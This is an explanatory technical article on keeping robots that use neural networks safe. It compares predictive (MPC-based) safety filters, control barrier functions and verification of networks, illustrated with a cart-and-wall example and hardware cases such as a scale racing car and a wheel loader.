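# Enforcing safety on robots with learned components: model predictive control versus neural networks in the loop

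## Learned components in a robot and two ways to keep it safe

Many robots now rely partly on neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable numbers that engineers fit to data rather than set by hand. The networks identify objects in camera images, predict how a robot will move and, increasingly, choose its movements. They tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data but can fail without warning on others. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of trusting such networks to the same complexity that makes them capable.

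A robot arm working beside a person, or a car on a road, needs a stronger safety argument than a good record so far. Engineers can make that argument in one of two ways. They can place a component with a model of the robot between the neural network and the motors and have it check or replace every command, so that the argument holds whatever the network outputs. Or they can analyse the network together with the robot it controls, and prove or statistically bound how the combined system will behave.

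### The control loop and the four places for a network

A robot repeats one cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings. Software turns the measurements into an estimate of the state, meaning the numbers that describe the robot at that instant, such as positions and velocities. A policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot knows to a command, picks the next command. Motors carry it out, the world changes, and the sensors measure again. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the physical part of the cycle as

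$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command, $w_k$ is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind, and $f$ is the dynamics model, the rule for how the state changes from one step to the next.

A network can sit in four places in this cycle. In perception, it turns camera images into quantities such as the distance to an obstacle. As a dynamics model, it replaces $f$ when nobody can write down the physics accurately enough. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a safety scheme whose model may be a neural network or a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. As a policy, the network chooses the command. The most ambitious current examples are the vision-language-action policies surveyed in *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), which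 turn images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements.

The fourth place is the safety check itself, where a network scores states or commands as safe or unsafe. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) addresses how to verify the whole system for robots that interact with other agents, when both the learned check and the inferences the robot makes as it runs may be wrong. Some kind of verification is necessary because training a network to recognise danger doesn't guarantee that it will.

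The effect of a network's mistake depends on where the network sits in the system. If the policy outputs a bad command, a later component may still catch it, but a wrong distance from a perception network feeds into everything downstream, including the component meant to catch errors. The cause of a failure is also hard to identify afterwards. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the chosen grasp unsuitable, or the movement late.

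### Constraints, safe sets and a cart in front of a wall

A constraint is a limit on states or commands that the robot must never break, such as a minimum distance to a person or a maximum torque. Checking constraints only at the present instant is not enough. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) describes a car whose steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road afterward, but it may have reached a state from which no steering can keep it there.

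A cart rolling towards a wall shows the same thing with numbers simple enough to check by hand. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall in metres and $v$ the speed of approach in metres per second. The cart can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in either direction, and it receives a new command every 0.1 s. The only constraint on its position is $d \geq 0$.

At full braking, a cart that approaches at speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2 \cdot 2) = v^2/4$ to stop. So an approaching cart can avoid the wall exactly when

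$$\frac{v^2}{4} \leq d.$$

A cart that stands still or rolls away needs only $d \geq 0$. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) derives the same set for a car driving at a wall, with an acceleration limit of 1 instead of the cart's 2.

If the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2.1 m/s, it has not yet broken any constraint, but it needs $2.1^2/4 \approx 1.10$ m to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall 0.73 s later at about 0.64 m/s. There is time for several more commands before the impact, but none can prevent it. At 2.0 m/s from the same spot, the cart could still have stopped just at the wall.

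To see that the boundary lies in the right place, follow the margin $m = d - v^2/4$. If $a$ is the rate at which the approach speed changes, somewhere between −2 and 2, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -v\left(1 + \frac{a}{2}\right).$$

While the cart approaches the wall, this is never positive, and it is zero only at full braking ($a = -2$). Full braking therefore keeps a margin of zero or more from shrinking, but nothing can raise a negative margin back to zero before the cart reaches the wall.

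The states that satisfy the condition form an invariant safe set. Every state in such a set meets the constraints, and from each one some allowed command always keeps the robot in the set. This set is the largest possible. Smaller ones are easy to find but often useless. For example, the states in which the robot stands still, clear of obstacles, form an invariant safe set, but Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) note in *The Safety Filter* that customers might be dissatisfied with a robot that stays in it. Large sets are hard to find. The general numerical method works on a grid over all states, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits it to about six in practice. The cart has two, but an arm with seven joints has fourteen, a position and a velocity for each joint. Much of the work on robot safety looks for ways around this limit.

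A safety filter uses such a set while the robot runs. It passes a proposed command on if the command is safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Suppose the cart is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s and the policy commands full acceleration. After 0.1 s the cart would be 0.99 m away at 2.2 m/s and would need 1.21 m to stop, so the filter must change the command. A crude filter would brake fully, while a gentler one would let the cart coast to 1 m at 2 m/s, which is exactly on the edge of the safe set. Coasting is the smallest change that keeps the cart safe here. For robots with more than two state variables, finding the smallest change means solving an optimisation problem at every step.

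Checking safety only at the time steps can miss violations between them, as Hsu and colleagues caution. A cart 2.5 mm from the wall at 0.1 m/s that brakes at 1.9 m/s² touches the wall and is 2 mm clear of it again by the next check. A safety proof has to cover such contact, even though it hardly matters for a cart.

### The network outside the proof, or inside it

The safety argument for the cart depends only on the distance, the speed, the braking limit and the rule that the filter blocks any command that leads out of the safe set. The cart would therefore stop short of the wall whether the policy was a large neural network, a person with a joystick or a random number generator. This is the arrangement in which the network is outside the proof. Wabersich and Zeilinger similarly describe their filter as turning a robot with constraints into a system to which engineers can apply any learning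 algorithm unchanged, even one with no safety guarantee of its own.

The network still drives the robot. When its commands are all safe, the filter passes them through unchanged. The robot's skill, speed and usefulness all come from the network, but the safety argument does not depend on it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the driving component grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that component. They add that engineers still need some confidence in that component even with a filter. If the filter has to override a bad policy at every other step, the cart avoids the wall but makes no deliveries.

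When the proof includes the network itself, there is no filter to correct its commands, so the cart's designer has to show that from every state in some safe set, the network's command keeps the cart in that set. Testing a million states is not enough, because untested states lie between them, so the proof has to cover whole regions of states at once.

The cart also shows why such proofs usually use a set smaller than the largest safe one. On the edge of the largest safe set, the cart must brake at exactly 2 m/s², so the proof fails if the network outputs 1.99 there. If the designer chooses the smaller set $v^2/3 \leq d$, which corresponds to braking at 1.5 m/s², the network only needs to brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder near the edge, which a trained network can plausibly do. However, the cart must then approach the wall more slowly. At 1 m, its speed limit drops from 2 m/s to about 1.73 m/s.

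| | Network outside the proof | Network inside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the command | The network, unless the filter changes it | The network |
| What the safety argument rests on | The filter, its model and the state estimate | The same kind of model and estimate, plus the network's outputs |
| After retraining the network | The argument still stands | Engineers must redo the proof |

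A single robot can have some networks that the safety proof depends on and others that it doesn't. If a filter plans with a learned dynamics model, the proof depends on that model but not on the policy. It also depends on a perception network that supplies $d$. If that network reports 3 m when the wall is 1 m away, the filter checks the wrong state. Much of the literature sets this problem aside. Brunke et al. and Wabersich et al. both assume that the controller can measure the state directly.

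Designers also combine the two arrangements. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a pipeline that splits a robot's learned system so that one network module can be analyzed. Before deployment, a verification tool divides that module's possible inputs into a region where the module provably meets the safety properties and a region where no proof succeeded. In the proven region, the robot executes the module's commands directly. Elsewhere, a run-time shield (another name for a safety filter) replaces unsafe commands. If the proven region covers most of the inputs the robot encounters, the shield is rarely needed.

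### Three kinds of assurance

Claims that a robot is safe differ considerably in strength. A deterministic guarantee covers every case within its stated assumptions. The cart has this kind of guarantee, because a filtered cart that starts anywhere in the safe set does not hit the wall, whatever sequence of commands is proposed.

A statistical guarantee puts an upper limit on the failure rate, with a given confidence, for cases drawn from a given distribution. Its strength depends heavily on what the rate refers to. Wabersich and Zeilinger require the robot to respect its constraints at all future steps with at least a chosen probability. Hsu and colleagues note that other methods bound the probability at each step separately. A per-step bound can be much weaker than it sounds. If a robot takes ten steps a second and has an independent 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step, its chance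 of staying safe for a full minute is about 55%.

Test results apply to other cases only if the trials were a fair sample of them. If 300 independent runs from the distribution the robot will face all end without a collision, the collision rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This is a modest statistical guarantee, and a much stronger one would take far more testing. Hobbs and colleagues cite the standard for commercial aviation, where catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take some three billion hours without a failure. Engineers can also search deliberately for failures, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. This is good at finding faults, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there are none.

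Training often includes a penalty for breaking a constraint. Brunke and colleagues rank this approach at the lowest of their three levels of safety, where the system only encourages the robot to respect its limits. Testing is needed to find out how safe the resulting robot is.

Which kind is good enough depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues accept failures from a robot vacuum cleaner if they are rare enough. They are warier about cars, because a system can fail every time in some unusual situation and still look safe on average.

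Even a deterministic guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. If a wet floor cuts the cart's braking from 2 to 1.6 m/s², stopping from 2 m/s takes 1.25 m, so a cart that the filter allowed to travel at that speed 1 m from the wall will hit it. The proof is still valid, but it assumed braking of 2 m/s². Hsu and colleagues make a similar point in response to the complaint that safety proofs promise "absolute safety". They argue that a guarantee applies only to a particular system, a particular class of failures and stated conditions, and that someone still has to establish that the conditions hold.

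### Where the two approaches came from

Safety filters descend from two older practices. One is to keep a trusted controller in reserve. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described the Simplex architecture, which lets a plant try out new control software while a simpler, trusted safety controller stands by to take over. They demonstrated it on a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software as it ran. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system built on the same principle, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 it pulled a student pilot's aircraft out of a dive after the pilot had passed out. Researchers are still developing the idea. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions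 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues for using Simplex on machines with little computing power to spare.

The other practice is model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead with a model by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first command and plans again. It originated in oil refineries and power plants. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, date Shell's first application to 1973. Much of MPC's appeal was that it could handle constraints, because a plant often earns the most at the limits of its equipment. Nikolaou, in *Model Predictive Controllers*, notes that constrained MPC had been used successfully for almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous proof of its stability. In 2018, Wabersich and Zeilinger combined the two practices in a filter that uses MPC to check whether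 a safe plan remains after the proposed command.

Proofs about neural networks are more recent. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time needed in the worst cases grows extremely fast with the network's size. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units, the small computing elements between input and output. The Reluplex tool proved properties of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones, with 300 units each. One such property was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. This property concerns only the network's output, and a proof that the two aircraft miss each other would also have to include how they fly. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many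 verification tools still handle only small or medium networks of a simple layered kind, while the most capable robot policies now use transformers and diffusion models, for which verification has barely begun.

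## Safety filters that solve an optimisation problem at every step

The filter for the cart relied on a formula for the safe set, $v^2/4 \leq d$, but most robots have too many state variables for anyone to work out such a formula. A predictive safety filter instead uses MPC at every step to search for a plan that starts with the proposed command, breaks no constraint and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. If the search succeeds, the command is safe, because the robot could still follow the rest of the plan.

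Assume for now that the model predicts the robot's movements exactly.

### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, define the filter through an optimisation problem. At step $k$ the robot is in state $x_k$ and the policy proposes the command $u^{\text{prop}}_k$. The filter solves

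$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{N-1|k}} \quad & \lVert u_{0|k} - u^{\text{prop}}_k \rVert \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_{0|k} = x_k, \\
& x_{j+1|k} = f(x_{j|k}, u_{j|k}), \\
& x_{j|k} \in \mathcal{X}, \quad u_{j|k} \in \mathcal{U} \quad \text{for } j = 0,\dots,N-1, \\
& x_{N|k} \in \mathcal{S}_T.
\end{aligned}
$$

$x_{j|k}$ and $u_{j|k}$ are the state and command planned for $j$ steps after step $k$, and $N$ is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ contain the states and commands that meet the constraints. $\mathcal{S}_T$ is the terminal set, the invariant safe set in which every plan must end. Engineers have a terminal controller for this set, a simple rule that keeps the robot inside it forever.

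One cycle runs as follows:

1. The sensors deliver the state $x_k$, and the policy proposes a command.
2. The solver searches for a sequence of $N$ commands that keeps the predicted path within the constraints and ends in the terminal set. Among all such sequences, it picks one whose first command is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. If the proposal can itself start a safe plan, the distance is zero and the command passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter outputs the closest command that can.
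4. The robot carries out this one command. At the next step the filter discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the new state.

The objective contains only the first command. The other $N-1$ commands show that a safe continuation exists, and the robot may never use them. In ordinary MPC, the plan is the motion the robot is meant to carry out, and the objective describes the task. A predictive filter for a delivery robot needs no information about deliveries, and its backup plans can simply be to brake and stand still, even if the policy weaves through a crowd.

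The filter's safe set consists of all states from which the optimisation problem has a solution. The filter doesn't compute this set in advance, but checks whether a state belongs to it by solving the problem for that state. This avoids a grid over all states but requires an optimisation at every step. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe this as moving the effort from the design stage to the running robot.

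### Why a safe plan always remains

A filter that finds a safe plan now is of little use if it cannot find another a tenth of a second later. It therefore needs recursive feasibility, which means that if the optimisation problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof constructs the next plan by dropping the first command from the old plan and adding a new one at the end.

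Suppose the problem has a solution at step $k$, with commands $u^*_{0|k}, \dots, u^*_{N-1|k}$ and predicted states $x^*_{0|k}, \dots, x^*_{N|k}$. The robot carries out $u^*_{0|k}$. Because the model is exact, it arrives in the predicted state, so $x_{k+1} = x^*_{1|k}$. Now consider this plan for step $k+1$:

$$u^*_{1|k},\; u^*_{2|k},\; \dots,\; u^*_{N-1|k},\; \kappa(x^*_{N|k}),$$

where $\kappa$ is the terminal controller. The plan has $N$ commands again. All but the last come from the old plan, so they lead through states that the solver has already found to meet the constraints, and they bring the robot to $x^*_{N|k}$, which lies in the terminal set. From there, the terminal controller applies an allowed command that keeps the robot in the terminal set. The new plan therefore satisfies every line of the problem. The same argument works at step $k+2$ and at every step after that, so a robot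 that starts with a safe plan always has one.

This proof does not depend on the command the network proposes. The command appears in the objective, so it affects which safe plan the solver picks, but it does not appear in the constraints that determine whether a safe plan exists.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's own version requires slightly less, in that their terminal controller must keep the robot within its constraints forever but may let it leave the terminal set. The added last step can then fail, so the problem may have no solution with the full horizon. In that case, their algorithm tries again with $N-1$ steps, for which the rest of the old plan is always a solution. If that keeps happening, the horizon shrinks step by step until the robot reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

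### The cart with a predictive filter

With the acceleration $a$ as the command, the cart's exact model over one step of 0.1 s is

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - 0.1\,v_k - 0.005\,a_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.1\,a_k.$$

The cart also needs a terminal set. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the simplest valid choice is the set of collision-free states with zero speed, provided the robot can remain stopped and the obstacles are stationary. For the cart, this means $v = 0$ and $d \geq 0$, and the terminal controller is the command $a = 0$. The horizon is 15 steps, or 1.5 s, and plans can only move forward or stand still.

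Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving at 1.9 m/s. It needs $1.9^2/4 \approx 0.90$ m to stop, so it is still safe, with about 10 cm to spare. The policy outputs an acceleration of +2 m/s². After one step at that acceleration, the cart would be 0.80 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s and would need 1.10 m to stop, so no plan that begins with +2 m/s² can stop it before the wall.

The closest command that still allows a stop satisfies

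$$\underbrace{0.81 - 0.005\,a}_{\text{distance left}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{(1.9 + 0.1\,a)^2}{4}}_{\text{distance needed}},$$

which simplifies to $a^2 + 40a + 37 = 0$. The root within the cart's limits is $a \approx -0.95$. The filter turns a request for full acceleration into moderate braking, and the cart arrives 0.815 m from the wall at 1.805 m/s, with no distance to spare. If the policy keeps asking for +2, the filter brakes fully from then on and the cart comes to rest just as it touches the wall. It has obeyed its only constraint. A designer who dislikes this outcome should demand $d \geq 0.2$, because a filter that changes commands as little as possible also changes them as late as possible.

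Stopping takes 11 steps here, so a horizon of 15 is long enough. With a horizon of nine, the problem would have no solution, because nine steps of full braking reduce the speed by only 1.8 m/s and the cart is moving at 1.9 m/s. The filter would then wrongly classify a safe state as unsafe. Designers can avoid this with a longer horizon, which requires more computation, or a larger terminal set, which takes more work in advance. If the terminal set is already the largest safe set, a horizon of one step is enough.

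Wabersich and colleagues show the same effect on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must hold upright with limited torque. With a horizon of two steps, the filter had a small safe set and overrode the proposed torque more than almost any other filter in the comparison. With 20 steps, or one second, its safe set was slightly larger than the one from a grid computation that left a small buffer for numerical errors.

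### What goes wrong without a terminal set

With the same cart and policy, but a horizon shortened to five steps and no terminal constraint, a plan only has to stay clear of the wall for half a second.

The policy outputs +2. The solver finds a plan that accelerates for one step and brakes for four, ending 12 cm from the wall at 1.3 m/s. This plan breaks no constraint, so the filter approves the command, which makes a collision unavoidable. One step later, the cart is at 0.80 m and 2.1 m/s. The only valid plan now is to brake fully throughout the horizon, and it ends with the cart touching the wall at 1.1 m/s. After another step, the problem has no solution, and the cart hits the wall 0.4 s later at 1.1 m/s, even under full braking.

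A longer horizon would have prevented this crash, because a plan that runs until the cart has stopped includes any collision along the way. Engineers sometimes rely on a long horizon, but for a robot more complicated than a cart, someone has to show how long it must be for every state the robot may reach. A terminal set makes this unnecessary.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, published a filter of this kind in November. It deals with a real weakness of the standard design. Many learned policies produce several candidate manoeuvres with different weights, for instance to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A filter that follows only the highest-rated one may stop safely in front of an obstacle and stay there. Jun and Joa instead describe the policy's output as a weighted sum of bell curves over whole paths,

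$$P(\xi) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \mathcal{N}(\xi;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m),$$

where $\xi$ is a whole path, $\mu_m$ is the path of manoeuvre $m$, $w_m$ is its weight and $\Sigma_m$ sets how far the filter may stray from it cheaply. The filter minimises $-\log P$, so it looks for the path that the policy rates as most likely among those that meet the constraints. If a wall blocks the favourite manoeuvre, the minimum moves to another one without any explicit rule for switching.

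The constraints in their problem are the starting state, the model and the limits on states and commands. There is no terminal set, and they state that the formulation does not guarantee recursive feasibility. They tested the filter in simulated parking, where a car had to reach any of four goals within 50 s. In half of the 100 runs, a wall blocked the goals that the policy initially preferred. The filter succeeded in 98 runs with a one-second horizon and in 99 with a two-second horizon. It never collided, and neither did the two other filters tested, but those two failed in every one of the 50 runs with the wall. The success rates therefore measure how useful the filters are and give little evidence about which is safer. If the 100 collision-free runs were independent samples of the situations the car will face, they would show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 3%.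 However, they were 50 pairs with shared starting points, all in a single type of car park.

The missing constraint also looks less serious in simulation than it is, because the simulated car reaches any commanded speed from 0 to 3 m/s within one 0.1 s step. It can therefore end almost any plan by stopping at once. A car that needs distance to brake would face the same problem as the cart. Jun and Joa name terminal sets and backup policies as future work. Without one of these, the method is a well-tested planner rather than a filter with a deterministic guarantee.

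### A miniature racing car and a wheel loader

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) describes an early hardware test in which much of the work went into the terminal set. The predictive filter had to keep a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 0.80 m wide. Its model had six state variables and included sideways tyre forces, which matter at racing speed. The filter planned 60 steps ahead and ran 80 times a second, so each plan covered 0.75 s.

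The terminal set contains states close to steady driving along the centre line, rather than a standstill, so a backup plan only has to get the car back under control. Tearle and colleagues approximated the car's behaviour near steady driving with linear equations at 21 values of the track's curvature, then computed one steering and throttle rule, and one ellipsoid around the steady state, that worked for all 21. Because the real equations are not linear, they also ran a thousand searches from random starting points for a state in the ellipsoid from which the rule would lead out of it, and found none.

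That is strong evidence but not a proof, because such a search can miss a counterexample. The terminal set is also invariant only while the curvature stays constant, so the guarantee does not hold where track segments of different curvature meet, though Tearle and colleagues report that the car coped with these joins in practice. They also let the solver exceed the track and terminal limits, with a large penalty, so that it would always return an answer.

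In one experiment, the untrusted controller was a person with a joystick who deliberately swerved towards the edge or failed to steer into bends. The filter kept the car on the track. In another experiment with the same filter, the untrusted controller was a small neural network that drove the physical car while learning to race by imitating an MPC controller. At first the network cut corners and the filter stepped in often, but after a few rounds of training there were almost no major interventions.

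Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, installed a similar filter on a much heavier machine, a 23.2-ton Caterpillar loader that bends in the middle. As with the cart, the terminal condition is based on stopping distance. At the end of every plan, both halves of the loader must be farther from each obstacle than its stopping distance plus an allowance for the swing of its joint. From their figures, the loader needs about $1.66\,v$ metres to stop from a steady speed $v$, including one control period of delay, or about 3.3 m at 2 m/s. If the solver finds no new plan, the loader follows the stored one and then stops.

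Two neural networks drive this loader. The first proposes a speed and a steering angle four times a second, and the filter can override these values. The second turns the approved speed into throttle, gear and brake commands. The filter models the machine and this second network as a single system that follows speed commands with a certain lag. The safety argument therefore depends on how the second network behaves, but not the first, and engineers who retrain the second would have to check the model again.

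In Roullier and colleagues' simulations, the filter with the standard objective, which compares only the first command with the proposal, got stuck at the first obstacle, where its speed command kept jumping back and forth. An objective that covers only the present command does not favour starting a detour early. They fixed this by running the policy forward in the model and penalising deviations from its commands and its path over the whole horizon. All the versions have the same constraints, so the proof applies to each. On a real work site, they placed the reference path 0.75 m from a wall, so the 3 m wide loader would have hit the wall had it followed the path exactly. The filter kept the side of the machine about 0.5 m from the wall.

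### One-step filters with control barrier functions

A robot with little computing power, or one that needs a new command every millisecond, may not have time to plan. If its designers can write down a safe set in advance, the filter can work with a single step. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) lists the usual ways to certify safety: invariant sets, used mostly in MPC; backup policies, used mostly in reinforcement learning; and control barrier functions (CBFs), used mostly in these single-step filters.

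A CBF is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the cart, the margin $h = d - v^2/4$ will do while the cart approaches the wall. The filter restricts how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot{h} \;\geq\; -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, often simply $\alpha(h) = c\,h$ with a constant $c > 0$. Far inside the safe set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the robot cannot cross.

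For many robots, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as in $\dot{x} = F(x) + G(x)\,u$. The filter then solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u^{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \nabla h(x)\,\bigl(F(x) + G(x)\,u\bigr) \geq -\alpha(h(x)),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of $h$, the list of its slopes in each state variable. The expression on the left of the constraint is $\dot h$ written out.

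If the command limits are also linear, this is a quadratic program (QP), a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Such problems have no false minima in which a solver could get stuck. The unknowns are the commands for a single instant, so there are two for the racing car, compared with 120 in its predictive filter, which also has to track the predicted states. The filter doesn't simulate anything, because $h$ already contains the information about the future. According to Wabersich and colleagues, the predictive filter for the pendulum needs several orders of magnitude more computation.

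For the cart, which has one command, the solution fits on a line. The barrier condition becomes

$$a \;\leq\; \frac{2c\,(d - v^2/4)}{v} - 2,$$

and the filter outputs the smaller of this bound and the proposed command. At 1 m and 1.9 m/s, $c = 10$ gives −0.97 m/s², close to the predictive filter's −0.95. With $c = 1$ the answer is −1.90, almost full braking. The difference shows up farther away as well. At 3 m and the same speed, $c = 10$ lets the policy's +2 pass, while $c = 1$ already cuts it to 0.21, even though the cart has 2 m to spare. A small $c$ thus gives a gentle approach to the wall and interferes with many commands that were safe. The predictive filter in its basic form has no such setting.

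The formula assumes that the filter checks the condition continuously. A computer that holds each command for 0.1 s needs a version for steps, such as

$$h(x_{k+1}) \;\geq\; (1-s)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < s \leq 1,$$

which lets the robot use up at most a fraction $s$ of its margin per step. With $s = 1$ the cart may use all of it at once, and the nearest safe command is −0.95 again. As Schoellig and colleagues note, the step version can lose the convenient form of a QP if the robot's equations are nonlinear, though the problem remains small.

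Engineers have used CBF filters on many kinds of robot. Examples collected by Wabersich and colleagues include a robot arm in an industrial kitchen, a four-legged robot that must place its feet on safe footholds, an automated semi-trailer truck, and a racing drone that stays within a virtual fence at 100 km/h using only its onboard computer.

### Why a valid barrier function is hard to find

The proof that a CBF filter keeps the robot safe is short, but it assumes that at every state in the safe set, some allowed command satisfies the barrier condition. This assumption is hard to meet, and the cart example shows how reasonable guesses fail.

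The obvious choice, the distance itself ($h = d$), doesn't work because its rate of change, $-v$, doesn't contain the command. The filter could detect that the cart is approaching too fast but couldn't correct it, since acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only later. The same problem occurs with every robot whose motors produce forces while its constraints concern positions, including most arms and legged robots.

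So $h$ has to depend on speed. A driver's rule of thumb is to stay at least one second's travel away from the obstacle, which gives $h = d - v$ (with $v$ multiplied by one second). Its derivative, $\dot h = -v - a$, contains the command $a$. At the edge of the safe set, where $d = v$, the condition requires $a \leq -v$. The cart can comply at speeds up to 2 m/s. At 3 m/s it would have to brake at 3 m/s², which exceeds its limit of 2 m/s², so the QP has no solution. At 5 m/s and 5 m from the wall, $h$ is zero and the state counts as safe, although the cart needs 6.25 m to stop. Below 2 m/s the rule is valid but conservative, allowing only 1 m/s at a distance of 1 m, where 2 m/s would be safe.

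The function $d - v^2/4$ avoids all this because it contains the braking limit. Deriving it took one line, since the cart has one motor, one obstacle and two state variables. For an arm with seven joints, each with its own torque limit, in a workspace with several obstacles, one function has to account for every way the limits interact. Engineers can try to certify a candidate with sum-of-squares programming, a method for proving that a polynomial is never negative, or design the barrier for a simplified model of the robot. Others train a neural network to serve as $h$, which then needs its own proof. Wabersich and colleagues conclude that how to find CBFs in a principled way under command limits is still an open question.

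Some published CBF filters are therefore weaker than they look. If nobody has checked that the CBF condition can be met within the robot's actual torque limits, the robot is safe only as long as the QP has a solution. A predictive filter without a terminal set likewise has no guarantee that its optimisation problem will stay solvable.

### Barrier functions built from invariant sets

For one class of robots, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search for $h$ by constructing a barrier from an invariant safe set $\Omega$ that engineers have already computed by another method. The set must be convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the robot's normal resting state must lie in its interior.

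Take that resting state as the origin and inflate or shrink $\Omega$ around it until its edge just touches the current state $x$. Call the scaling factor $\gamma(x)$. It is 0 at the centre, 1 on the edge of $\Omega$ and larger outside. The barrier is

$$h(x) = 1 - \gamma(x).$$

For linear models with convex constraints, this function is always a valid CBF, even with command limits, because the computation of $\Omega$ already accounts for them. A state 80% of the way to the edge of $\Omega$ has $h = 0.2$. With $s = 0.3$ in the step condition, the next state must have $h \geq 0.14$, so it can be at most 86% of the way to the edge. Engineers get the early, smooth corrections of a CBF filter and can adjust them through $s$ without changing the safe set.

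The set $\Omega$ can even be the safe set of a predictive filter, which is never written down explicitly. The filter then plans from the next state onward and scales all the limits in the plan, including the terminal set, by a common factor. $\gamma$ is the smallest factor for which a plan exists. This combined filter keeps the large safe set of a predictive filter, but also its computing load. In a simulation of a car's steering, it planned 80 steps ahead and took about 6 ms per decision.

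The method becomes very fast when the set is simple enough to write out. On a test bench, the same group used it to keep the currents of an electric motor within limits. They solved the QP in advance for all possible inputs, which divided the inputs into 127 regions, each with a simple formula. The controller needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and finding the right region and applying its formula takes at most 28 microseconds.

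The restriction to linear models is serious for robots. Linear models work well for a motor at constant speed or a car that steers gently at a fixed speed, but not for the racing car at the limit of its tyres or an arm that swings through its whole workspace. For these, the designer must still either plan at every step or find a barrier by hand.

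## Model error and learned dynamics models inside the optimiser

The proof that there is always a safe plan assumed that the robot arrives exactly in the state the model predicted. No physical robot does, and a filter that intervenes only at the last possible moment leaves no room for error. In the earlier example, the filter let the cart reach a point 0.815 m from the wall at 1.805 m/s, where it needed all of that distance to stop. If the cart ends up 1 cm closer to the wall than predicted, the next optimisation problem has no solution.

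The usual remedy is a tube, a region around the planned path that contains the real path for every disturbance within an assumed bound. The filter accepts a plan only if the whole tube meets the constraints.

### How wide the tube must be

The difference between what the model predicts and what the robot does is the model mismatch. Suppose it never exceeds $w$ in a single step. If the robot carried out its planned commands blindly, these errors would add up, so with $w = 1$ cm a plan of 15 steps could be off by 15 cm at the end. For a robot that balances a pole, where small deviations grow by themselves, it would be worse. The robot therefore measures how far it has strayed from the plan and adds a correction:

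$$u_k = v_k + K(x_k - z_k),$$

where $z_k$ and $v_k$ are the planned state and command, $x_k$ is the actual state and $K$ is a table of fixed gains. With suitable gains, the correction shrinks any existing deviation by a factor $\rho < 1$ at every step, while new mismatch adds at most $w$. The largest possible deviation $r_k$ after $k$ steps therefore follows

$$r_0 = 0, \qquad r_{k+1} = \rho\, r_k + w,$$

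and writing out the steps gives a geometric series:

$$r_k = w\,(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{k-1}) = w\,\frac{1-\rho^k}{1-\rho}.$$

With $w = 1$ cm and $\rho = 0.8$, the tube extends 1 cm to each side of the plan after one step, 1.8 cm after two and 2.44 cm after three. It approaches but never reaches 5 cm, however long the plan is.

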